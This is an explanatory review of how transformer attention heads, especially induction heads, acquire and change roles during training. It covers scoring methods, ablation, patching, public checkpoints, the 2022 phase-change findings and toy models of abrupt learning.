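# How attention heads acquire, specialize and change their roles during training

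## What an attention head does and how its role is measured

An attention head is a part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, that moves information from one position in a text to another. A small model has a few dozen heads, and a large one can have more than a thousand. When training starts, their weights are random and no head has a distinct role. By the end, many heads have recognizable roles. For example, one head may attend to the previous word at almost every position, while another copies names from earlier in the text. To study how heads acquire these roles and whether they keep them, researchers need to know what a head computes and have a test for its role that they can repeat at different points in training.

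### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training consists of many small steps, each of which computes the loss on a batch of text and shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in a direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one step.

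Each token starts as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to them instead of replacing them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which layers communicate. A layer usually consists of a set of attention heads and a block called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions.

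The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to score or remove a single head. Each head also works in a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. Two heads can therefore write to the same vector without interfering with each other, and a head in a later layer can pick out what one particular earlier head wrote.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

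At each position i, with vector xᵢ, a head uses three learned matrices to compute a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. The attention weight from position i to position j is

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the query vector and j runs over position i and everything before it. If three positions have scores of 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A fourth matrix, W_O, then turns the weighted values into the head's output:

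hᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The head adds this output to the residual stream at position i.

The four matrices fall into two pairs. W_Q and W_K act only through their product, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which determines where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this the query-key (QK) circuit. W_O and W_V act together as W_OV = W_O W_V, the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head writes from the positions it attends to. The two circuits are separable. If we store every attention pattern from one run of a model and force those patterns into place in a second run, the QK circuits have no effect on the second run, but the OV circuits still determine what the heads write. Training can change either circuit without the other, so a head can attend to the right place and still write nothing useful.

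### The two-head induction mechanism

Take a text with token A at position 5, token B at position 6, and A again at position 20. Induction is the guess that B will follow once more. A transformer can make the guess with two heads in different layers:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 6 attends to position 5 and adds a transformed copy of A to the vector at position 6. That vector now holds B plus a mark that A came just before.
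2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 20 forms its query from A. Its keys come from the part of the stream that holds the marks, so the key at position 6 matches the query and position 6 gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head's OV circuit reads B at position 6 and writes a vector at position 20 that raises the logit of B.

The mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it also works on random sequences that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that induction suggests comes next (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

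The mark in step 1 is indispensable, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose the previous-token head puts all its attention on the preceding position, and write M for its OV matrix. After it has run, the vector at position j is xⱼ + M xⱼ₋₁. Leaving out the constant √d, the induction head's score from i to j is then

xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + xᵢᵀ W_QK M xⱼ₋₁

The first term compares the current token with the token at j. Induction needs the second term, which compares the current token with the one before j. That term exists only because an earlier head moved information about the preceding token to j. Accordingly, Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in standard one-layer models, where no head can read another's output. Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when a later head builds its keys from an earlier head's output, and Q-composition or V-composition when it builds its queries or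 values that way.

Heads in real models match the diagram only approximately. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, reported replacing the attention scores of such heads in two-layer models with idealized ones. Using exact previous-token attention avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches avoided only about 65%, and also matching on two preceding tokens avoided another 10%. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a software bug that affected their composition diagram, and the corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also use information from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

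Induction heads can also work in a second way. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an earlier head that finds the previous A and copies its *position* to the current token. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there, which is Q-composition. A test that only checks whether the model repeats random text cannot distinguish the two procedures.

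### Scores from attention patterns

The least compute-intensive test of a head's role uses only its attention weights. Researchers run the model on text where they know which tokens a head of a given type should attend to, and average the weight each head puts on those tokens. For previous-token heads, Olsson and colleagues average the weight from each token to the one before it on ordinary training text. For induction heads, they use random tokens, because on ordinary text a head could score well just by attending to words that plausibly come next.

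Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use a sequence of 50 random tokens r₁ … r₅₀ followed by an identical copy r′₁ … r′₅₀. Their induction score adds up the attention from each token in the copy to the token that followed its first occurrence:

S = Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), for i from 1 to 50

The score is the attention on the target tokens divided by the total attention, so it lies between 0 and 1, and it is averaged over 1,000 random sequences. With four tokens instead of 50, the sequence might be K R T M K R T M. The second K should attend to the first R, the second R to the first T, the second T to the first M, and the second M to the second K. If a head puts weights of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6 on those targets, they sum to 3.0 out of a total attention of 4, and the score is 0.75. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.16 here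 and about 0.014 on the full-length test.

Scores are a matter of degree, so labeling a head "an induction head" requires a cutoff, and studies use different ones. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads in each model. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, divides a head's attention to the target by a baseline for other positions and counts the head as part of the induction circuit if the ratio is at least 50 (100 for previous-token heads). The choice matters in studies of training because a top-2% rule returns some heads at every checkpoint, even one saved before any head does induction, while a fixed threshold can return none.

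Attention weights can also overstate how much a head does. A head with nothing to match often attends to the first token, where the value vector is small and almost nothing moves. (Researchers call a head that does this on nearly any text an attention sink.) Elhage and colleagues therefore prefer to multiply each weight by the size of the value vector. Attention scores don't measure the OV circuit, so Olsson and colleagues needed a separate copying score, which measures how much of the total increase in the logits a head raises goes to the token it attends to. They mistakenly left a start-of-text token out of that test, which gave abnormally low scores to some heads that did match prefixes on real text.

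### Ablation

Ablation tests whether the model needs a head. Researchers replace the head's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measure the change in loss or task accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt use the average because zeros can push later layers into states that never occur in normal use.

A second choice, whether to let the ablation change later heads' attention patterns, matters more for induction. In a full ablation, the missing output affects everything downstream. Olsson and colleagues mostly used a "pattern-preserving" ablation instead. They stored all attention patterns from an intact run, then held them fixed while setting the head's output to zero. This measures what the head contributes through later heads' values and to the final prediction, but not what it contributes through their keys (K-composition). A previous-token head whose only use is to mark positions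 for an induction head would therefore look almost useless, because the induction head would still attend to the right position.

Removing any few heads may hurt a model's performance, so a careful ablation needs a control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares the effect of removing three or four high-scoring induction heads with that of removing random heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, one of the open models described below, accuracy on synthetic induction sequences fell from 4.80% to zero without the four induction heads and to 1.30% without four random ones. In the smaller OLMo 1B, accuracy fell from 1.00% to 0.05% without the induction heads but rose to 2.20% without random heads. The direction is clear enough, but the counts are small. Xu uses the same recipe on a batch of 2,000 sequences, and 1% of that is 20 sequences.

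A null result is harder to interpret, because if two heads do the same thing, removing either one may have little effect while the other remains. Models with MLPs carry the opposite risk, which Olsson and colleagues also point out. Removing a head can shift an MLP's inputs and break the MLP, even though the head had no real part in the behavior.

### Patching

Activation patching tests a component by restoring its activation rather than removing it, as ablation does. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The first run stores the model's internal activations on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the clean run. If the answer moves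 from Rome toward Paris, that component carries information that matters for the answer.

The usual measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run, and −2 after patching one head. Patching the head restored 2 of the 8 points, an effect of 0.25. The result depends on how one corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping in a similar word with adding random noise to the word's vector, and in GPT-2 small the two methods identified different heads for the same task. Under noise, one head that earlier work had found helpful seemed to hurt performance. They recommend the swap because noise gives the model inputs unlike those it normally receives.

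Some roles are defined only by a patching test. For example, a function vector (FV) head outputs an encoding of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as translation. To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffle the answers in prompts with ten worked examples, so that the examples no longer show the task. They then insert a head's average output from intact prompts. The resulting increase in the correct answer's probability is the head's FV score.

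Patching can also test a whole group of components, called a circuit. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) keep the proposed circuit intact and feed corrupted activations into everything else. They look for the smallest circuit that gives at least 80% of the full model's performance.

### One head, two results

A hypothetical model has two induction heads, each with an induction score of 0.9. Its loss on the repeated half of a random sequence is 1.0 nat. Removing either head alone raises the loss to only 1.05, but removing both raises it to 7.0. Each head therefore seems unimportant when heads are ablated one at a time, despite its high induction score. Both heads rely on a previous-token head, which has an induction score close to zero because it always attends one position back. Fully ablating that head raises the loss to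 nearly 7.0, so by ablation it is the most important head in the model.

A milder gap of this kind turns up in practice. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) presents a method for finding the training examples that promote a head's behavior. For induction heads, the method did worse when it used only the prefix-matching pattern than when it used the whole head, including copying. The reliability of a claim that a head has "lost" its role depends on the test used.

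### Models with public checkpoints

Most companies release at most the finished model, so research on how heads change during training relies on a few projects that also released checkpoints, above all Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million parameters (48 heads) to 12 billion (1,440 heads), on the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so neighboring late checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. This spacing is adequate for studying slow changes but coarse for fast ones. In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and only one Pythia checkpoint,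 step 2,000, falls in that window.

A single training run may also be unrepresentative. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) therefore trained nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and released about 7,000 further checkpoints. The runs differ only in their seed, which controls the initial weights and how documents are shuffled and packed into batches. Most runs developed alike, but two of the ten at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in loss and ended as outliers. Anyone studying only one of those two would have drawn odd conclusions. These runs don't show how much results depend on the seed in larger Pythia models.

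The Allen Institute for AI has released the other main family. *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, along with the training code and the training data in order. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) has a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 small MLPs and uses eight of them for any given token. Only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters are therefore active at once. This design changes the MLPs but not how the attention heads work.

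These releases lack checkpoints from the start of training. Xu notes that the first public checkpoint of OLMo 1B comes after 2 billion tokens and that of OLMoE after 20 billion, by which time induction heads have usually formed. The newer OLMo-2 1B release partly fills this gap with 37 early checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000 (*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, 2026).

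A researcher can run the same test at each checkpoint and compare the lists of heads. Some differences between the lists will come from the test rather than from training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026), a study of heads that push a model either to copy an answer or to give the correct one, selected heads twice with the same model weights, using two different sets of questions. In Pythia models, the overlap (heads on both lists divided by heads on either) was only 0.25 to 0.67.

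Even a perfect test of a head's role would leave a harder problem, which is deciding whether the role at a later checkpoint is still the same one. A head might have an induction score of 0.8 at two checkpoints, but removing it might badly damage the model at the first and barely affect it at the second, because another head has learned to do the same thing. Or the head's score might drop to zero while a neighboring head's rises, and the model might repeat random text as well as before.

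## The phase change in which induction heads appear

Induction heads appear early in training, over a short period. Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported this in 2022 and called it "the phase change", comparing it to ice melting. They used the term for an abrupt change during training that alters the model's behavior and is visible both in overall measurements, such as the loss, and in individual heads. They claimed that several measurements change together in one narrow window. They also argued, more tentatively, that induction heads are responsible for most of the improvement in in-context learning. The evidence on timing has held up better than the evidence for this causal claim.

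### Four changes in one window

The window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues define it, means that a model predicts better the further it gets into a text. They took 10,000 passages of 512 tokens each and computed

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

averaged over the passages. The score is negative when the model does better late in a passage, so people usually quote its size. If the loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the improvement is 0.4 nats, and the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early on. Before the window, the models improved by less than 0.15 nats. After it, they improved by about 0.4. The positions 50 and 500 were arbitrary, but other choices gave much the same result.

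Three other things happened in the same window:

- Induction heads formed. The prefix-matching scores of a few heads rose steeply.
- The loss curve had a bump, a stretch where the loss fell visibly faster than just before or just after. Everywhere else the curve only flattened.
- The trajectory of per-token losses turned. The researchers recorded each checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and treated the results as one long vector. They then plotted the vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. The path bent sharply in the window.

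Models with only one layer showed none of these changes.

Changes in individual predictions also suggest that the model learned to copy from earlier in the text during the window. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model that had been through the window was much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times. But it was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement at English would not explain that mistake.

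### The 34 models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with one training run each. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half of them without MLPs. Six were larger, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest were small models trained only on books and models with a modified architecture. The models trained on books went through the same change. Later papers tend to describe the study as smaller than it was. Yin and Steinhardt describe it as a study of attention-only models with one to three layers, and Xu as a study of models with at most 100 million parameters.

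The team tracked the small models more closely than the large ones. They saved 200 checkpoints of each small model over about 10 billion tokens, but only 14 or 15 of each large model, each at double the step count of the last. Around the phase-change window, the large models' checkpoints fall at about 2.1 billion tokens and then at 4.3 billion or later, so a change that took a whole doubling of training would look like a jump between neighboring points. The team acknowledges that changes occurring together are weaker evidence when there are only 15 points in time.

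Elsewhere, the paper gives an earlier window for the small models, about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The learning rate (the size of each training step) was scheduled to rise until 1.5 billion tokens, which falls inside that window. The end of this rise could have affected the timing of the phase change, but it can't be the whole explanation, since one-layer models on the same schedule had no phase change.

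### Six arguments about cause

The paper has six arguments that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The authors graded each one themselves, and a dash below means that they offered no evidence of that kind:

| Argument | Small, no MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heads and score change together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
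| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Removing the heads lowers the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| 4. Some induction heads do abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| 5. The mechanism should help in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |

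The grades are for the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning. The paper gives higher grades to the evidence that they account for *some* of it, particularly for argument 5.

More than 75% of the final in-context learning forms in the same window in which induction heads appear, and two sharp changes are unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models. But they could have a common cause. The model may learn at this point to make heads in different layers work together, which would allow induction heads and other multi-head mechanisms to form at the same time. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that the coincidence does not show that the formation of induction heads caused in-context learning.

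**Smeared keys.** An ordinary induction head needs an earlier head to mark each position with the token before it. Olsson and colleagues built that information into the architecture by mixing each key with the preceding one:

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, while the ordinary one-layer models trained for comparison did not. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than usual.

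This is a true intervention, and it shows that a single layer is enough for much better in-context learning once keys include information about the preceding token. The intervention isn't specific to induction, though, because every head gets access to that token and could use it for something else. The smeared-key models also had only one or two layers, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

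The paper's best evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, in which the team removed heads one at a time from the small models at successive checkpoints. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

Removing most of the other heads improved the score. The proposed explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or by copying. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, copying can improve predictions more, so the gap in loss between token 50 and token 500 grows. The results were less clear in models with MLPs. One induction head in the six-layer model had the opposite effect from the rest.

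The 2022 study did not ablate heads in its large models, because the compute required grows faster than model size. Yin and Steinhardt later filled part of this gap by removing induction heads from fully trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, sparing those that were also function vector heads. In models above 345 million parameters, this hurt the in-context learning score more than removing function vector heads did, though the difference shrank with size. In models below 160 million parameters, neither removal did clearly more damage than removing random heads, which fits poorly with the 2022 results for small models with MLPs.

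*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a narrower test on eight small open models. Removing the single top induction head reduced a synthetic copying score significantly more than removing random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. In the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or not significant. Removing the MLP in the same layer reduced the score at least as much as removing the head. Removing one head can understate what a group of similar heads does, so these results don't refute the 2022 claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. But outside small attention-only models, the ablations give much stronger support for induction heads contributing some in-context learning than for their contributing most of it.

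In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the induction test on random tokens and also match more abstract patterns. One attends to the corresponding word in another language when the model translates, though its copying score was only 0.20, against 0.89 for a head that copies literally. Another handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention goes to earlier lines of the same type. These hand-picked examples show that such heads exist, but not how much of the model's in-context learning they account for.

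The fifth argument is that induction works like a nearest-neighbor search through the text so far, which improves as there is more text to search. This is a good reason to expect induction heads to contribute to in-context learning, but it doesn't show how much they contribute. The sixth argument is that the curves for large models look like those for small ones. The paper notes, however, that large models have many more heads, which could form other multi-head mechanisms in the same window of training.

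### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models on the same data, each with 1 billion parameters and the same design as Pythia. For one model, they left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair in the passage. This excluded 31.7% of tokens from the loss and removed most of the incentive to copy.

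At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the modified model with 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%, so the modified model's low accuracy was not due to a general loss of training signal.

The modified model had no phase change. It still learned tasks whose answers the model must produce rather than copy, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. It averaged 19.5% over 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, the modified model did better, at 22.1% compared with 15.1%. The two models began to learn these tasks at about the same time.

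Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the in-context learning score using only tokens that copying could not predict. The sudden jump disappeared even in the ordinary model. This supports the 2022 account of the score, since the jump does seem to come from copying. It also means the score is a poor guide to when other kinds of in-context learning appear. Yin and Steinhardt call the score "token-loss difference" for this reason, and found that few-shot learning depends mainly on function vector heads. The main comparison used one seed per model, but two further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

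### Is the change really abrupt?

How abrupt the phase change looks depends partly on the time axis. Pythia models train on 300 billion tokens, so on a linear axis a window from 2.5 to 5 billion takes up less than 1% of the graph and looks like a vertical line. On a logarithmic axis running from the first step to the last, the same window is one doubling out of about 17, or 6%, which is still narrow but looks more like a slope. The small models of 2022 trained on only 10 billion tokens, so their window from 1 to 3 billion is a fifth of the run. It contains about 40 checkpoints, enough to show the phase change as a steep curve with a beginning and an end.

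Counting training in steps or in tokens doesn't change the shape of one run if the batch size is fixed. It does change which of two runs looks earlier. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters with many batch sizes B (passages per step) and context sizes C (tokens per passage), and added six Pythia models. They fitted three straight segments to each curve of prefix-matching scores and took the first bend as the moment of emergence. The number of steps before that bend followed

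U ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps (46 million tokens) for a batch of 16 and 780 steps (about 410 million tokens) for a batch of 512. The larger batch therefore takes fewer steps but many more tokens. Model size made no significant difference. A window given in tokens, like the one from 2022, thus depends partly on the training setup.

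The rise was also less steep with shorter contexts and with text that had fewer repeated pairs of tokens. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. Changing the batch size shifted when the rise began but did not clearly change its slope. The sudden formation of induction heads is clearly not a fixed property of transformers, though these results don't explain why it happens.

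The choice of metric can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Accuracy is a well-known example, because a model gains nothing by moving the right token from 50,000th place to second, then gets full credit for moving it to first. This can't explain the 2022 result, since losses and attention weights are continuous. In one model, Aoyama and colleagues also compared prefix matching, the head's direct effect on the right token's logit, accuracy, and the right token's average rank. All four changed abruptly at around the same time, with accuracy slightly behind.

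Even a continuous measure can make a change look more sudden than it is, because the softmax can turn steady change in the weights into a sudden change in an attention pattern. Suppose a head chooses among 50 positions, and the target's score before the softmax rises steadily while the others stay at zero. As that score goes from 0 to 2, attention to the target rises only from 0.02 to 0.13. As it goes from 2 to 6, attention rises to 0.89.

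There is some evidence that heads change a great deal before they show any induction behavior. Xu tracked how many dimensions a head's outputs spread over, using the participation ratio. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while the head still showed no preference for the induction target. The measure isn't specific to induction, so the rise doesn't show that the head was already developing that role.

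Şahin and colleagues found that prefix matching in the ordinary model rose suddenly even with checkpoints saved every 100 steps, or about 210 million tokens. In the modified model, the only head to score above 0.8 took 1,800 steps to develop. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), however, divides the event into parts, placing the development of the induction circuit in a small model across two successive stages of training.

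### Later measurements of the timing

The finding that induction heads appear early in training has replicated well, at least in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues found that the heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens in most models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt put their emergence near step 1,000, which is 2.1 billion tokens.

Xu gives a later figure for Pythia 1B, about 6 billion tokens, but it is based on checkpoints with a gap between 1.1 and 6.3 billion. In a separate check at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), Xu's data include a head that attends to the induction target 125 times as much as the baseline, far above the cutoff of 50, so at least one induction head had formed by then. This is compatible with the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, which puts the start of the rise in Pythia at about 0.8 billion tokens, though they used Pythia models to fit it.

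The evidence from the other open models is less informative. In OLMo 1B, Xu first found three heads above the cutoff at 23 billion tokens, after finding fewer at 10 billion. OLMoE already had at least five at its first public checkpoint, so they could have formed at any time before 20 billion tokens. OLMo may form induction heads more slowly, or requiring three heads above a high cutoff may be a stricter test than looking for the start of a rise. Either way, the range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens describes one laboratory's training runs, and other runs can fall well outside it.

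### What happens afterwards

The phase change describes when induction heads first appear. The 2022 paper's claims about the rest of training are weaker and mostly concern the in-context learning score, which stayed near 0.4 nats after the phase change ended. The score was also nearly the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score subtracts out that early advantage.

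The model can therefore change a lot internally while its score stays constant. The loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, so the gap stays the same only if the loss at token 500 falls just as much, from a better starting point. Olsson and colleagues say that this may require additional mechanisms, and that their case for induction heads is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training. The small attention-only models were the only ones in which ablations showed that induction heads still accounted for most in-context learning at the end, and those training runs were short.

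A steady score also doesn't mean that the same heads stay in place. In the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained, 12 of 128 heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8, and many heads peaked suddenly and then declined. Xu found that the number of strong induction heads settles early, but which heads they are keeps changing. Xu also found that attention sinks become common in OLMo and OLMoE only much later. The 2022 models showed a hint of later reorganization too. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that did not do induction developed in the second half of training, and removing it had much the same effect as undoing the phase change. The 2022 paper lists this among its unexplained results.

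## Why heads form suddenly and stop resembling one another

Induction heads appear suddenly, even though gradient descent changes a model's weights only slightly at each step. Heads in the same layer also end up with different roles, even though they share a design and process the same text. Most explanations of these two facts come from models trained on artificial tasks and small enough to analyze mathematically. Of the work below, only the two studies of training data used language models trained on ordinary text.

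### A product of three small numbers

Suppose a behavior depends on three parts with strengths a, b and c, and works only to the extent that all three are present. A simple loss with this property is

L = (1 − abc)²

With very small steps, gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = 2(1 − abc) bc

and changes b and c in the same way. The rate for a contains the product bc. If b and c are both 0.01, a grows by only 0.0002 per unit of time, however useful it will be later.

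If all three start at the same value x₀, they stay equal, and their common value follows dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x³). While x is small, the solution is close to x = x₀/(1 − 2x₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(2x₀), so x shoots up shortly before then. For x₀ = 0.01, the exact solution gives:

| Time | a = b = c | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 47.5 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
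| 49.1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 49.7 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The loss takes 48.7 units of time to fall to 0.9, then about one more to fall to 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.01, it appears to stall for nearly 4,900 steps, then drops in about 100. An initial value of 0.001 makes the plateau ten times as long but doesn't change the length of the drop.

The length of the plateau depends strongly on the number of parts. With one part, the loss (1 − a)² falls fastest at the start, so there is no plateau. With two parts starting at 0.01, the loss reaches 0.9 at time 1.6 and 0.1 at time 2.5. Adding a third part makes the plateau about 30 times as long as it is with two.

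The plateau lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is at neither a minimum nor a maximum. Moving a, b and c from zero to a small value ε lowers the loss by about 2ε³, which is two millionths for ε = 0.01. Making one of the three negative raises the loss by the same amount. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) proved the corresponding result for three vectors in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, extending a two-part model by Jermyn and Shlegeris. They then tested whether a real induction head has parts of this kind.

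### Fixing parts of the computation during training

Singh and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the model had to predict. Labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so memorizing which label belonged to which character did not help.

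The models first reached a plateau at 50% accuracy, where they had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not to tell which was right. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The models also handled characters and label pairs they had never seen in training.

To find the parts behind this change, the team used a method they call clamping, in which they replaced some of the model's activations with ideal values at every training step and let the model learn the rest. They clamped activations rather than weights because a head must read from the directions in the residual stream that earlier heads write to, and these directions depend on the initial weights. A new model's second layer learned much more slowly when they gave the model a finished first layer from a different seed than when they gave it one from its own seed.

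| What they clamped | What remained to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| One head's previous-token attention | Nearly everything | Much the same |
| The first layer's whole contribution | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
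| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: position marking in the first layer, and matching and copying in the induction head. The evidence is most direct for matching and copying, because the clamps isolated each one. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the first two parts and treated copying as easy.

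Experiments that changed the data support the division between matching and copying. Using more characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the formation of the induction head.

Clamping also exposed a problem with studies that only examine checkpoints. When the team gave each checkpoint from an ordinary run a perfect attention pattern, the ability to copy seemed to appear suddenly. Yet a model that had the perfect pattern throughout training learned to copy smoothly. In an ordinary run, copying improves slowly until matching works, so the jump in its curve comes from other parts of the model. A sudden rise in one head's score therefore doesn't show that the cause lies in that head.

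### Why several induction heads form

All eight heads in the second layer learned to do some induction. The strongest, Head 3, solved 98% of the sequences when it was the only active head in its layer. Removing only Head 3 also left accuracy at about 98%. Removing any other single head had almost no effect.

The extra heads weren't necessary for the final result. When Singh and colleagues trained models with only one active head in the second layer, each of the eight heads could learn the task, but later than the full model did. Having several heads seems to speed up learning, and nothing in the task removes the extra ones afterwards. The first layer also had redundant heads, with three previous-token heads, one of which provided input to at least three induction heads.

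The team also considered whether later heads form to correct the errors of earlier ones, but the evidence was mixed. Head 3 made more mistakes than Heads 1 and 5 when copying two of the five labels, which suggests some division of labor. But the other heads did not do better than usual on the sequences that Head 3 got wrong. Head 5, for example, solved 56% of them, compared with 65% of all sequences. Those sequences may have been harder.

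### Nineteen numbers, three of which matter

The product model treats its three parts alike, so it can't predict the order in which they develop. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues derived an order for a similar task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). Their model receives N pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and must output that item's label. It has two layers with one head each, and it stores each layer's output next to the input instead of adding the two.

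This model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of an item's vector. For D = 64, that is about 115,000 weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can move them in only 19 independent directions, whatever the size of D. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. Rotating all the item vectors then leaves the average gradient unchanged, which rules out nearly every pattern in the weights except multiples of a few fixed matrices. The researchers call the 19 multipliers pseudo-parameters.

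In experiments, only three of the 19 became large:

- α makes each label in the first layer attend to the item before it.
- β makes the final item in the second layer attend to the label whose stored item matches.
- γ sends the label found by the second layer to the output.

These are the three steps of induction. When the team held the other 16 at zero, the head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner.

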